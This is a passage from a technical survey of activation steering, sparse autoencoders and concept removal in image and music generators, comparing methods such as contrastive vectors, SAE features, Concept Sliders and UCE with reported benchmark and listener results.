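DoCo removes Snoopy about as well as steering does but changes everything else far less. Steering changed even unrelated pictures, such as those of legislators, much more than DoCo did.

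Steering worked better than SPM and DoCo when the prompt avoided the concept's name, because it corrects the activations instead of relying on particular words. Prompts such as "A mouse from Disneyland" still produced Mickey Mouse after SPM or DoCo was used to erase him. In 185 comparisons between steering and SPM on such prompts, human raters found that steering had removed more of Mickey in 156 cases and SPM in 4, and judged the rest equally clean.

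If the rule uses the same vector at every denoising step, without clipping, it is a fixed matrix multiplication. Developers can then merge it into the last weight matrix of each cross-attention layer, so steering adds no computation during generation. The group has not tested the method on networks without cross-attention layers, so it is unclear whether it works on multimodal DiTs such as FLUX.

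Because the correction depends on the current activation, the rule is a simple form of feedback control. A counterpart for adding a concept would supply only what is missing:

h' = h + max(t − s · h, 0) s

With a target t of 3, the rule would push the example activation by 2 and leave one already at 3.5 unchanged. Such a rule might also help with video, where the position of a moving object isn't known in advance, because the dot products could show which tokens to steer. But it would need a direction whose dot products differ clearly between the object's tokens and the rest, and it could not determine where to place an object that isn't in the video yet.

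### A few shared layers for music

Gaintseva and colleagues steered every cross-attention layer, whereas Staniszewski and colleagues first used activation patching to find the layers that matter. They took captions from a music dataset and changed one property, for example by replacing "female" with "male". Then they swapped the text keys and values one layer at a time, as in the image experiments.

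The concepts were vocal gender, tempo, mood, six instruments and three genres. For each concept, the group used up to 256 caption pairs, with eight starting noises per pair. They used MuQ and CLAP, two models that compare sound with text, to score how well the result matched the concept, then computed the normalised effect described earlier from these scores.

Ace-Step and Stable Audio Open, a diffusion transformer, each have 24 cross-attention layers. In Ace-Step, layer 8 had an average effect of 0.49 and layer 7 had 0.29, while most other layers stayed below 0.04. In Stable Audio Open, the effects were 0.51 for layer 13, 0.22 for layer 12 and 0.12 for layer 14. In AudioLDM2, a U-Net with 64 cross-attention layers, the researchers selected layers 45–51, although only layers 45, 46 and 51 exceeded their threshold of 0.10.

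The group calls these layers a semantic bottleneck and contrasts them with image generators, where different kinds of concept mostly had separate layers, although style and facts entered SDXL at the same ones. A researcher who wants to steer a new musical property can try the two or three bottleneck layers first. For Ace-Step, 34 caption pairs per concept always identified the same two layers as the full set, and a search of that size takes about 33 hours on one graphics processor.

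### Scoring the change against the damage

A steering method can always add more piano to a track by damaging the rest of it, so measuring only the amount of piano is not enough. Staniszewski and colleagues measured how much the concept increases as the steered track becomes more different from the original.

Let a(α) be the similarity between the track steered at strength α and a description such as "a piano song". The gain in alignment is

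Δa(α) = sign(α) × (a(α) − a(0))

The sign makes a successful removal count as a gain. Let d(α) be the distance between the steered and unsteered tracks according to LPAPS, a measure of perceived difference. Preservation is then

p(α) = d(α_max) − d(α)

The final score is the area under the curve of Δa against p. The group chose α_max for each method so that the largest distance roughly matched the distance caused by replacing the prompt for the whole run.

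Suppose two methods both gain 0.06 in alignment at the maximum distance of 4. At distance 2, method A has gained 0.04 and method B only 0.02. If straight lines connect these points, the area under them is 0.14 for A and 0.10 for B. A scores higher because it gains more alignment for a moderate change to the track.

### Prompts, weights and activations compared

The main comparison used Ace-Step to generate 30-second tracks from 100 prompts at 30 steering strengths, half of them negative. The nine concepts were piano, violin, type of guitar, mood, tempo, vocal gender, rap versus singing, jazz versus rock, and classical versus electronic music.

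Prompt switching starts with the ordinary prompt and, after some denoising steps, changes to one that names the concept. An earlier switch has a stronger effect. Concept Sliders train a small set of added weights for each concept. FreeSliders need no training and add the difference between the network's predictions for two opposite prompts. AUSteer is a variant of the contrastive vector that keeps only the numbers in the activation that change in the same direction for most prompt pairs. The last method combines features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) into a steering vector.

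The table gives the average area and its standard error over the nine concepts in both directions.

| Method | Where it acts | MuQ | CLAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE vector | Layers 7 and 8 | 0.118 ± 0.019 | 0.070 ± 0.013 |
| Contrastive vector | Layers 7 and 8 | 0.104 ± 0.019 | 0.065 ± 0.011 |
| AUSteer | Layers 7 and 8 | 0.096 ± 0.016 | 0.063 ± 0.012 |
| Concept Sliders | Weights, all layers | 0.086 ± 0.010 | 0.067 ± 0.011 |
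| Prompt switching | Prompt | 0.084 ± 0.019 | 0.049 ± 0.010 |
| AUSteer | All layers | 0.081 ± 0.020 | 0.058 ± 0.013 |
| FreeSliders | Predicted velocity | 0.079 ± 0.012 | 0.049 ± 0.009 |
| Contrastive vector | All layers | 0.075 ± 0.016 | 0.046 ± 0.010 |
| Shifted word vector | Encoded prompt, one word | 0.035 ± 0.011 | 0.024 ± 0.006 |
| Shifted prompt vectors | Encoded prompt, all words | 0.014 ± 0.007 | 0.011 ± 0.004 |

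The benefit of choosing the layers is well supported, although many of the error ranges overlap. Those ranges mostly reflect how much easier some concepts are than others, a problem that comparing the methods concept by concept avoids. Measured with MuQ, the contrastive vector did better at layers 7 and 8 than at all layers for each of the nine concepts. Measured with CLAP, it did better for eight.

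The SAE's advantage over the simple contrastive vector is less certain. The SAE scored higher on seven concepts when measured with MuQ and on five when measured with CLAP. The group also tuned the number of SAE features for each concept, choosing from 36 combinations, while the contrastive vector had no such setting.

### Where choosing layers helps, and where it does not

To test whether steering the other layers would have the same effect, the group steered every layer except the located ones. The table gives the MuQ area for the contrastive vector, averaged over piano, tempo, mood and female vocals. Scores can be compared within a row but not between rows.

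| Generator | All layers | Located layers only | All except located layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AudioLDM2 | 0.149 | 0.406 | 0.031 |
| Stable Audio Open | 0.310 | 0.334 | 0.158 |
| Ace-Step | 0.055 | 0.083 | 0.021 |

"Bottleneck" describes AudioLDM2 well but Stable Audio Open less accurately, because the other 21 layers there achieve almost half as much as the three located layers. How well the word fits also depends on the concept. In Ace-Step, the other layers could not add a piano at all (−0.008, against 0.141 for the located layers). For tempo, the other layers reached more than half the score of the located layers in all three generators.

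The choice of layers affects how well AUSteer works. Without a restriction on layers, it selects the numbers across the whole network that differ most consistently between prompts with and without the concept. For piano, 59% of the selected numbers were in layer 22 and 2.4% were in layers 7 and 8. Restricting AUSteer to layers 7 and 8 raised its average score for piano from 0.049 to 0.102. But it did better without the restriction for tempo and type of guitar, where about half or more of the selected numbers were already in those two layers. The piano result agrees with the video experiments, in which the layers where probes decoded physics most accurately were not those where damage had the most effect.

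Concept Sliders did worse when restricted to two layers, with their area falling by 21% measured with MuQ and 25% with CLAP. Staniszewski and colleagues suggest that sliders add new mechanisms to the network instead of using existing ones. Another possible reason is that two layers have far fewer weights to train or change than the whole network. Local training can still work in other cases, since training only three located layers in SDXL improved its spelling. Prompt switching also lost about a fifth of its area when the new prompt reached only layers 7 and 8, while FreeSliders hardly changed.

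Choosing layers also helped when steering several concepts at once by adding their vectors. For piano and violin, the contrastive vector scored 0.094 at the located layers and 0.048 at all layers. In each of nine combinations of two or three concepts, the best method acted only on layers 7 and 8.

### What listeners heard

Changes that score well on automatic measures may still sound unpleasant to people, so the group asked 32 listeners to rate tracks steered towards or away from piano, female vocals and speed. The listeners used a slider to change the steering strength while the music played, then gave marks from 1 to 5. The study collected 1,279 sets of ratings, but only seven listeners completed all 15 trials.

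Listeners rated whether the concept had appeared without spoiling the track, and they gave the contrastive vector at layers 7 and 8 the highest average, 3.32. AUSteer at those layers scored 3.24 and the SAE 3.22. In direct comparisons, listeners preferred the contrastive vector at layers 7 and 8 in 47% of cases and the same vector at all layers in 15%; the rest were ties. These results support the choice of layers, but not the SAE's first place in the automatic ranking. The study did not include Concept Sliders, the strongest competing method that doesn't use activation steering.

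Musical experience affected the ratings. Among the versions restricted to layers 7 and 8, listeners with little musical skill rated FreeSliders highest, at 3.38, while more skilled listeners gave it 2.71 and preferred AUSteer and the contrastive vector. The groups were too small to establish a general rule, but a study with only less skilled listeners might have ranked the methods differently.

### Notes and tempo in an autoregressive generator

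MusicGen generates a track from beginning to end, so a researcher can change the steering as the music progresses. Zhao, Beaglehole and colleagues (2025) did this with the large, 48-layer version of MusicGen in *Steering Autoregressive Music Generation with Recursive Feature Machines*.

They obtained their directions from probes. A recursive feature machine trains a nonlinear probe to predict a concept, such as the note C, from an activation. At each example i, the probe has a gradient g_i, the direction in which a small change to the activation raises the prediction fastest. The method combines the gradients into a matrix,

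M = (1/n) Σ g_i g_iᵀ

and finds the direction q to which the probe is most sensitive on average (the eigenvector of M with the largest eigenvalue). It then stretches the activations along the sensitive directions and trains the probe again, for 15 rounds in all. For an ordinary linear probe, every g_i would be the same, and q would simply be the direction of the probe's weights.

Zhao and colleagues trained the probes on SynTheory, a synthetic music dataset that Wei and colleagues had built for their own probes. During generation, Zhao and colleagues added the direction q to the residual stream. Adding it equally to all 48 layers at every step made the sound worse, so they steered more strongly in layers with accurate probes and added q at only a randomly chosen 30% of steps.

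They compared steering against adding a short note to the prompt, such as "Note: C#". They used separate probes to test whether the finished music had the requested property. The table gives the probes' accuracy in per cent at the highest steering strength.

| Property | Chance | Prompt only | Steering only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | 8.3 | 43.6 | 82.4 | 95.2 |
| Chords | 25.0 | 26.7 | 34.4 | 34.7 |
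| Intervals | 8.3 | 10.4 | 22.3 | 24.5 |
| Scales | 14.3 | 19.0 | 17.6 | 23.0 |
| Chord progressions | 5.3 | 6.5 | 11.4 | 12.9 |
| Time signatures | 12.5 | 13.9 | 24.5 | 26.7 |

Steering reliably controlled only notes. For the other properties, it usually worked better than prompting but still failed in most cases. Some of the gain could come from music that scores well on the probes without sounding right, because the steering directions came from probes of the same kind trained on the same collection. The group therefore checked the notes with a chromagram, which needs no probe. The requested note was the strongest in 66% of steered tracks, 36% of prompted tracks and 85% of tracks that used both. The improvement is real, though somewhat smaller than the probes indicated.

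The group measured tempo by counting how many sounds began per second. Prompts for slow and fast music gave 25.0 and 30.6, while steering gave 18.7 and 31.7. Steering therefore slowed the music much more than prompting did, but sped it up only slightly more.

Twelve people also rated tracks for sound quality and for how well they matched the requested property. Tracks made with the refined steering averaged 70 to 73 points for notes, chords, intervals and tempo, compared with 55 to 60 for unsteered tracks. For tempo, steering all layers equally scored just as well as the refined steering.

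The group varied a note over time by making the strength of its direction rise, fall or oscillate. The probe's estimate of the note followed each pattern. In a crossfade, the push towards one note faded out over 1,500 generated steps while the push towards another grew. The first note gave way to the second, but the average match with the text prompt was 0.250, compared with 0.318 for a constant note at the same maximum strength. The formula for these schedules doesn't include the random skipping of steps, which may be one reason the match was lower.

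### When steering beats a better prompt

A prompt is hard to outperform when the concept has a familiar name and the user wants more of it. In the Ace-Step experiments, the MuQ area for the positive direction, averaged across the individual concepts, is 0.142 for both prompt switching and the contrastive vector at layers 7 and 8. Prompt switching did slightly better for female vocals.

The contrastive vector outperformed prompt switching only in the negative direction, where it averaged 0.067 and prompt switching averaged 0.026. Part of this gap comes from the prompts for piano and violin, where the contrasting prompt left out the instrument without an instruction to avoid it. But prompt switching also did badly where the contrasting prompt named a clear alternative, such as electric guitar or singing.

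Steering also allows finer adjustment than prompt switching. Staniszewski and colleagues measured smoothness by increasing the strength in even steps and calculating how much the resulting gains in alignment varied in size, so a lower score is better. With MuQ, the contrastive vector at the located layers scored 0.063 and prompt switching scored 0.185. For someone who wants a slightly faster track, smoothness may matter more than the total area.

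Steering is also useful for properties that text prompts barely control, as the results for individual notes show. However, the prompts in that comparison were only short labels, and a more musical description might have worked better. Combining prompts with steering gave the strongest control over notes and tempo, but in the independent check on chords, it did no better than steering alone.

### Why large strengths damage the output

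Later layers have learned to process the activations that occur in training. A contrastive vector for piano comes from a difference of ordinary size between activations, and adding ten times that difference may not produce more piano. Scaling the vector also scales its unwanted parts by the same factor.

Normalisation only partly solves this problem. Staniszewski and colleagues point out that a normalisation layer follows each steered attention layer and brings the activations back to a normal size. But it can't restore the original proportions between the piano part and the rest. In the two-number example, the part of h unrelated to the piano has length 3, and the whole activation has length 3.16. If the activation is rescaled to length 1 without a push, the unrelated part has length 0.95. A push of 2.5 before rescaling reduces this to 0.65. A push of 25 reduces it to 0.11, so the next layer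 receives almost nothing about the music except the piano.

The damage also accumulates, because a change at one layer stays in the residual stream, and further layers and denoising steps can add to it. In an autoregressive generator, the steered tokens also become context for all later ones. This helps explain why steering fewer layers often works better. At the full strength used in the comparison, AUSteer lowered a 10-point sound-quality score by 0.15 from 7.40 when applied at all layers, but by only 0.01 when applied at layers 7 and 8. These small losses show that steering was safe within the chosen range, but stronger steering may not be.

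Zhao and colleagues saw clearer damage in MusicGen. When they steered towards a time signature, the Fréchet distance from unsteered music rose from 0.16 at the lowest strength to 0.49 at four times that strength. Steering with two directions at once did more damage. For notes at the highest strength, the distance was 0.18 when they steered notes alone and 0.93 when they added a second property, while the match with the text prompt fell from 0.30 to 0.13. The probes still detected the requested note in 92% of these tracks. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the music had become less varied and therefore easier to classify.

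## What do sparse autoencoders add?

To compute a contrastive vector, a researcher first has to name a concept and write prompts with and without it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns thousands of directions from a large collection of activations, and the researcher works out afterwards what each one represents.

### Why one neuron responds to several concepts

A neuron is a single number in an activation. Bau and colleagues looked for concepts in GANs one neuron at a time, but many neurons respond to unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents far more concepts than its activations have numbers. This can work because only a few of the concepts are present at any one place. *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi, 2025) describes superposition as the core assumption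 behind SAEs.

Suppose an activation has three numbers and the network represents four concepts:

bicycle = (1, 0, 0)

red = (0, 1, 0)

stairwell = (0, 0, 1)

dog = (0.6, 0.8, 0)

Each concept has its own direction, but the first neuron responds to both bicycles and dogs, and the second to both red things and dogs. An SAE tries to recover the four directions from many unlabeled activations.

### Encoding and decoding

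Most of the studies below use a TopK SAE. For an activation h, it computes

z = TopK(ReLU(W_enc (h − b)))

ĥ = W_dec z + b

Each row of W_enc gives one feature a score. ReLU sets negative scores to zero, and TopK keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero. The columns of W_dec are the feature directions, so the reconstruction ĥ is the offset b plus a sum of at most k directions, each multiplied by its score. Training adjusts both matrices and b to reduce the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖². Older SAEs have no TopK step. Their training also penalises the sum of the scores, which favours small scores but doesn't fix how many stay above zero.

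In the example, take k = 2 and b = 0, and use the four directions for both matrices. The activation h = (3, 0.1, 2) gives these scores:

- bicycle: 3
- red: 0.1
- stairwell: 2
- dog: 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 1.88

TopK keeps bicycle and stairwell, so the reconstruction is 3 × (1, 0, 0) + 2 × (0, 0, 1) = (3, 0, 2). It removes dog, whose score came almost entirely from its overlap with bicycle.

These weights don't always work well. A dog alone, with h = (1.8, 2.4, 0), scores 3 for dog and 2.4 for red, and the reconstruction is (1.8, 4.8, 0). This is one reason SAEs learn the encoder's weights separately from the feature directions.

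To switch the bicycle off, a researcher could set its score to zero and decode, which gives (0, 0, 2). But this also loses the 0.1 that the SAE failed to reconstruct. It is safer to subtract the feature from the original activation:

h − 3 × (1, 0, 0) = (0, 0.1, 2)

Adding the same amount instead doubles the bicycle's contribution and gives (6, 0.1, 2). Adding an absent feature works the same way. Steering with an SAE therefore uses the same formula as steering with a contrastive vector, but the direction comes from the SAE.

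### Training on image generators

In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on SDXL Turbo, a distilled version of SDXL that needs only one to four denoising steps. They chose the four of the U-Net's 11 transformer blocks whose removal affected the image most. One is in the shrinking half, one in the middle and two in the expanding half. They trained a separate SAE on each block's update, which is its output minus its input. They generated images from 1.5 million prompts, and with 256 positions per image this gave each block 384 million vectors of 1,280 numbers. The best SAEs had 5,120 features, of which at most 160 were active at any position.

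The block in the shrinking half affected the composition of the whole picture. In the expanding half, the earlier block added local details and the later one added colour, texture and style. The middle block's features had subtle effects and were harder to interpret.

The SAEs learned only from one-step images, but their features also worked with four steps and in the full SDXL model, which uses 20 or more. Reusing them saves a lot of training. Gaintseva and colleagues also found that steering vectors from distilled models worked in the full models.

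Full SDXL uses classifier-free guidance, which affects how a researcher should add a feature. When Surkov and colleagues added a "tiger texture" feature to both the prompted and unprompted runs, the texture did not appear. It did appear when they added the feature only to the prompted run, at half the strength. Adding it to the prompted run and subtracting it from the unprompted run worked best. The guidance formula explains this order. With w = 4, adding a feature only to the prompted run has five times the effect of adding it to both, as described earlier, and also subtracting it from the unprompted run raises this to nine times. This assumes that the feature has the same effect on both predictions, which is only roughly true.

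SAEs can also fail in a way that a reconstruction score doesn't reveal. When Shabalin and colleagues trained them on the residual stream of FLUX.1, a model with 12 billion parameters, more than 99% of the features were dead, meaning they almost never activated. The SAEs still explained over 60% of the variance in the activations. Most of that variance lies along a few dozen directions, as described earlier, so the few surviving features concentrated there. If activations vary 100 times as widely along one direction as along another, missing the narrower one entirely adds only a ten-thousandth as much squared error as missing the wider one.

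The group rescaled the activations before training so that all directions varied equally, which reduced the share of dead features to less than 30%. Another common remedy is to add a loss term that makes inactive features reconstruct what the active ones missed, but this did not solve the problem on FLUX.1 without rescaling.

### Giving the features names

A trained SAE is a list of numbered directions, called features. To name each feature, researchers look at the images or sounds that activate it most strongly. With thousands of features, they need to automate this.

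To label features in Stable Diffusion 1.4, Tinaz and colleagues generated images from 40,000 prompts and used existing vision models to find and outline the objects. They labeled a feature "dog" if the overlap between the area where it was active and the outlined dog was more than half of the total area the two covered. As with Bau and colleagues' GAN units, a feature gets no useful label if it represents something the vision models can't outline.

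Shabalin and colleagues used Gemini 2.0 Flash, a language model that accepts images, to label SAE features and individual neurons. The model was given images with the active areas marked in blue and described what they had in common. In a separate call, it judged whether the description fitted a single marked image. SAE features scored better than most neurons, although a few neurons scored extremely well. But the test used only images that activated the feature, so a label such as "hat" could pass even if the feature did not activate on most hats.

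The group also tested inference-time decomposition of activations (ITDA), a faster method that takes minutes. It builds a list of actual activations, adding those that the current list reconstructs poorly, rather than learning directions. ITDA's automatic score was about as good as the SAE's, although the group found when it looked at the features that ITDA's mostly captured colours, textures and regions, while the SAE's captured objects such as hats and faces.

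Labelling features in music models takes more listening. In *Discovering and Steering Interpretable Concepts in Large Generative Music Models*, Singh, Cherep and Maes (2025) trained SAEs on the residual stream of the small and large versions of MusicGen. Each token covers about 20 milliseconds, which is too short to recognise anything, so they averaged each feature's activation over whole clips of about ten seconds. They estimate that playing ten clips for each of 655 features would take 18 hours, not including the time needed to choose labels.

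They used about 160,000 clips, five layers of each model, and SAEs with 4 or 32 times as many features as the activation has dimensions. They kept only features active in 1% to 25% of the validation clips, which left 4,697 across all the SAEs. Half of these came from a single SAE on layer 2 of the large model, where fewer than 4% of the 65,536 features passed.

The group used Gemini 1.5 Flash to label each feature from the ten clips with the highest activation, and used existing audio classifiers to produce other labels. They then used CLAP to score how well each label fitted the clips. The classifiers' labels generally scored higher. In the large model, labels fitted better for features in later layers than in early ones, so the layer with the most features did not have the clearest ones.

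In the human check, 80 people heard three clips for each feature, chose the best of several proposed labels and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Average confidence was 3.96 for the classifiers' labels and 3.19 for Gemini's. These ratings measure only how sure people were of their choice among the proposed labels. Testing whether a label is correct would require people to use it to predict which new clips activate the feature.

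### Sounds without an established name

Many of the features in MusicGen match familiar categories, such as taiko drums, baroque harpsichord and rock guitar solos. Others are easy to hear but have no standard name. Singh and colleagues found one for "electronic beeps and boops", one for bell-like sounds that oscillate, and one for a single instrument holding a single note. A fourth responded to piano in pop ballads with the rigid timing and flat dynamics of computer-played music.

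The clearest advantage of SAEs over the methods in earlier sections is that they found these features without the labelled examples a probe would have needed. Separately trained SAEs also sometimes found the same feature, which is some evidence that such features are more than accidents of training. For example, three SAEs with different settings produced a "distorted rock" feature at layer 36. But the group picked these cases as the clearest, so they don't show how often this happens.

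### Features over the denoising steps

SAEs can also show how a picture develops. Tinaz and colleagues trained separate SAEs for the beginning, middle and end of the 50 denoising steps in Stable Diffusion 1.4, at three places in the U-Net. They predicted where an object would appear by comparing a noun from the prompt with the labels of the most active features at each position.

At the first step, when the decoded image still showed nothing recognisable, the overlap between the predicted areas and the finished objects averaged about 0.26 of their combined area, the same as for two equal squares that share 41% of their area. This is a rough outline at best, and since objects tend to be near the middle of a picture, a map that always marked the middle would also score above zero. Accuracy had nearly stopped rising by the middle step. These results agree with Chen and colleagues' finding that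 probes could read an object's outline by the second of 15 steps.

The group then tried to control the layout by adding the features for a bee, a book or a dog in one quarter of the picture and subtracting them everywhere else. In the early steps, this moved the object to the chosen quarter, but the edit had to be strong. They suspect this was because the U-Net's skip connections and the run without the prompt carried information around the edit. In the middle steps, the same edit no longer moved objects. In one case, it turned a teacup into a book instead of moving the large book that filled most of the scene. In the final steps, it changed only small details.

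Style followed a different pattern. Adding a "cartoon" feature across the whole picture in the early steps changed the layout but not the style. In the middle steps, it gave the picture a cartoon look without changing the layout, and in the final steps it changed only fine texture.

The early failure may also have occurred because the feature used there never represented a cartoon style. The SAEs for different steps have different features, so the group had to find an early counterpart for the cartoon feature. They chose the feature with the most similar label, but the labels list objects, and a cartoon style is not an object.

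Sharing one set of features across the steps avoids this matching problem. In *SharedSAE*, Lei and Yao (2026) trained a single SAE with 10,240 features for all 50 steps of SDXL and the four blocks that Surkov and colleagues studied. Each block has a small trained map that converts its activations to a common format, and an adjustment that depends on the denoising step shifts the feature scores. Without the maps, many feature directions became redundant.

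Lei and Yao used this common set to follow concepts through the network. Early in denoising, features in the shrinking half accounted for most of the activity linked to objects such as trains and horses. The share from the middle and expanding parts grew as denoising continued, but the block in the shrinking half still contributed most for the majority of concepts.

The features that represent a concept also change during generation. In the shrinking half, the average overlap between a concept's five strongest features and its five strongest at the first step fell from 0.746 to 0.485. This is compatible with Surkov and colleagues' earlier finding that features stay highly similar from one step to the next, because small changes add up. If 99% of the features survived each step and lost ones never returned, 61% would remain after 49 steps.

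Lei and Yao report that their shared SAE leaves 40% of the variance unexplained on average, against 49% for the separate SAEs trained on SDXL Turbo. These figures are not directly comparable, because the separate SAEs ran on one-step images and the shared one on 50-step images. When the starting noise changed, about seven of a concept's ten most relevant features stayed the same in the shared SAE, compared with eight or nine in the separate SAEs. It is therefore better to select such features over several starting noises.

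Features don't always match the categories people expect. One feature in the shared SAE was among the top ten for cats, dogs and horses, and it was active on the animal's body in each picture. Subtracting it to remove a horse could therefore also change a dog.

### An SAE on the text encoder

Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, trained an SAE on the text encoder of Stable Diffusion instead of the image backbone. They used the encoder's second-to-last layer and treated each prompt token's vector as a separate example. To steer image generation, they pushed the encoded prompt towards a feature and the encoding used for the run without the prompt away from it.

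The text encoder is simpler to work with because it runs once per image and its tokens correspond to words. This let the group discard features that didn't respond to nouns, adjectives or adverbs, leaving about 10%. For each remaining feature, they generated four images with and without steering and asked a vision-language model what had changed. The answers included "elderly", "neon" and "desert".

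But a feature from an SAE on the text encoder is tied to a word rather than a place in the picture, so it can't move an object to the left or reveal details that come from the starting noise. Shabalin and colleagues also argue that such an SAE is less likely to find the concepts that the image transformer itself uses.

Olson and colleagues used CLIP to measure the similarity between images and prompts for 100 combinations of a prompt and an attribute. Steered images scored 0.216 against the original prompt and 0.228 against the prompt with the attribute's name added, a small but statistically clear difference. Unsteered images scored 0.264 against the original prompt, so steering reduced similarity to that prompt by 0.048, four times the 0.012 gained by adding the attribute's name. The comparison doesn't include the similarity between unsteered images and the longer prompt, so one can't tell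 how much of the gain comes from steering and how much from the longer wording.

The group found Stable Diffusion 3.5, which combines three text encoders, much harder to steer with this method. Many of the SAE's features had no clear meaning.

### Do SAE features steer better than simple directions?

SAEs have a mixed record in language models. Singh and colleagues cite AxBench, a 2025 benchmark in which even simple baselines outperformed SAEs at steering. They also cite Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, who argued the same year that SAEs are good for steering if the researcher selects the right features. Peng and colleagues argued in 2025 that SAEs are useful for discovering unknown concepts but not for acting on known ones.

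Selection matters because a feature that responds to a concept may be unable to produce it. The MusicGen study illustrates this. Singh and colleagues steered with

h' = h + αβf

where f is the feature's direction, β is its highest activation in the clips that activate it most, and α is the strength. They used the prompt "Simple melody" with α = 1 and measured whether the music became more similar to those clips. It did for 268 of the 1,071 features they tested, or 25%. The share ranged from 15% to 35% depending on the SAE. The other features may have little influence on the output, or the push may have been too strong for them, since the group tested only the full strength.

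Ten listeners then compared an example of the target sound with three versions of a track: one unsteered, one steered with the SAE feature, and one steered with a random vector of the same size. They matched the SAE version to the example in 66 of 100 trials and each of the others in 17. Chance would have given about 33. This is good evidence that some features control the sound, but the trials used only the 50 features that had steered best, and the study did not test a contrastive vector.

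Surkov and colleagues made a more demanding comparison with an image-editing benchmark called RIEBench. They generated two images from the same noise with prompts that differed in one respect, such as "a cute little pig with big eyes" and "a cute little bunny with big eyes". A segmentation model outlined the animal in each image. They then ranked the SAE features by how much greater their share of the total activation was in the pig than in the bunny, and generated the bunny again while adding the top pig features and subtracting the top bunny features. The benchmark has 296 such pairs in nine categories, including changes of object, pose, colour and style.

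They scored each result on how well it matched the pig prompt and how much it differed from the original bunny image. They repeated the test with individual neurons and a steering baseline that subtracted the whole update in the bunny's area and added the whole update from the pig's. For the same amount of change to the picture, edits with SAE features matched the new prompt better than both alternatives in eight of the nine categories. The exception was deleting an object, where the object often just moved elsewhere.

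This is the best evidence in favour of SAEs on an image generator, but the baseline was weak. The baseline transplanted everything in the marked area, including accidental details that a contrastive vector would average out over many pairs. The researchers could adjust the strength of both methods, but with the SAE they could also choose how many features to transfer. Even so, they describe the baseline as highly effective, and the SAE's results became more like the baseline's as they transferred more features. The SAE's advantage seems to come from transferring only part of the difference between the images.

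Staniszewski and colleagues compared an SAE with a contrastive vector in their music experiments. The SAE did slightly better on automatic measures but not with listeners. These results are better for SAEs than AxBench's, but they don't show a clear advantage over a well-chosen simple direction.

Training an SAE takes far more data than computing a contrastive vector. Surkov and colleagues collected 384 million vectors per block, while Gaintseva and colleagues computed a vector for Snoopy from 50 pairs of prompts. For a concept with a familiar name, a contrastive vector is the sensible first choice unless someone has already trained an SAE for the model. If nobody has named a sound, there is no prompt to start from, but an SAE can still find it. Researchers could then collect clips with and without that sound and compute a contrastive vector from them.

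### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck avoids the search for names by deciding on them in advance. It is a layer in which each number represents one named concept, such as "smiling" or "glasses", and the rest of the generator has to work from those numbers. To change the picture, a user changes the number. Training adds a term to the generator's usual loss:

total loss = generation loss + γ × concept loss

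The concept loss measures how far the layer's values are from the labels, and γ sets its weight. Surkov and colleagues point out that this approach requires labelled concept data, and cite Ismail, Adebayo and colleagues (2023), who applied it to image generators, including diffusion models.

A list of named concepts can't describe a whole picture. If the layer held only "smiling" and "glasses", the generator couldn't represent the background, so it needs another channel for everything without a label. But information about glasses may also pass through that channel, and then changing the number for "glasses" may have little effect.

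Developers can also add a bottleneck to a trained generator by leaving its weights unchanged and training a small network that turns an activation into named values and back. This takes much less compute than training a new generator, but the picture loses whatever the small network fails to reconstruct. An SAE has the same weakness if its reconstruction replaces the activation, but not if the researcher adds features directly to the original activation.

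| Method | Labels | Fidelity | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | None for training, some for naming features | Original activation kept if features are added to it | Named and unnamed concepts, but with unpredictable boundaries |
| Bottleneck from the start | Examples of every concept | Generator has to satisfy two goals at once | Concepts on the list |
| Bottleneck added afterwards | Examples of every concept, or a classifier to label them | Reconstruction error affects the output | Concepts on the list that the activations already represent |

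Some methods combine the two approaches. *CASL* (2026) describes training an SAE on U-Net activations without labels, then using labelled examples for the smaller step of learning a linear map that links selected features to human-defined concepts. The remaining features can still be used to discover other concepts. For example, such a map could represent "horse" by combining the feature shared by cats, dogs and horses with others that are specific to horses. But it can only combine features the SAE has learned, so a concept that the SAE failed to reconstruct would still be missing.

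## Can a concept be removed from a generator?

Subtracting a steering vector or an SAE feature weakens a concept in one picture, but a developer who wants a generator to stop imitating a living artist needs to keep the style out of every picture. Removal has two tests: the generator no longer produces the concept when prompted for it, and it can still produce everything else. Both tests are needed because a generator that produces only noise would pass the first, and an unedited generator would pass the second.

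### Measuring removal

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024) built *UnlearnCanvas*, a benchmark that applies both tests. They started with 20 photographs of each of 20 kinds of object, such as dogs and horses, and used commercial software to redraw every photograph in 60 styles. They then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on these images and trained a classifier to recognise the style and object.

If the target is Van Gogh's style, removal accuracy is the share of images prompted for Van Gogh that the classifier does not label as Van Gogh. The two retention scores are the share of images in other styles that still get the right style label and the share of images that still get the right object label.

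Software makes each style very uniform, so the classifier recognised 98% of the styles in generated images. A classifier trained on real paintings recognised only 56.7% in images from a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2. But the software-made styles are less realistic, because they are filters that the generator has only just learned. Removing one may be easier than removing a painter whose work appears throughout an ordinary training set.

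### Training, editing weights or changing activations

Retraining the generator without any images of the concept would be the most thorough method, but it takes too much compute for large models. Fine-tuning takes less, and a 2023 method called ESD fine-tunes the denoising network until a prompt that names the concept produces roughly what an empty prompt would. Each new concept needs another round of training.

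Closed-form edits use a formula to calculate new weights and need no training. Some methods instead leave the weights alone and change activations while the generator runs. Gaintseva and colleagues, for example, removed Snoopy with a steering vector.

Unified Concept Editing (UCE), published in 2024, is a closed-form edit of the cross-attention matrices that turn prompt vectors into keys and values. Let W_old be such a matrix, c_i the vector of an unwanted concept, c_i* the vector of a neutral replacement, and c_j the vector of a concept to keep. As Kumar and colleagues describe it, UCE looks for the new matrix W that minimises

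Σ_i ‖W c_i − W_old c_i*‖² + Σ_j ‖W c_j − W_old c_j‖²

The first sum makes the unwanted concept produce the neutral concept's keys and values, and the second holds the other concepts in place. The solution is

W = W_old (Σ_i c_i* c_iᵀ + Σ_j c_j c_jᵀ) (Σ_i c_i c_iᵀ + Σ_j c_j c_jᵀ)⁻¹

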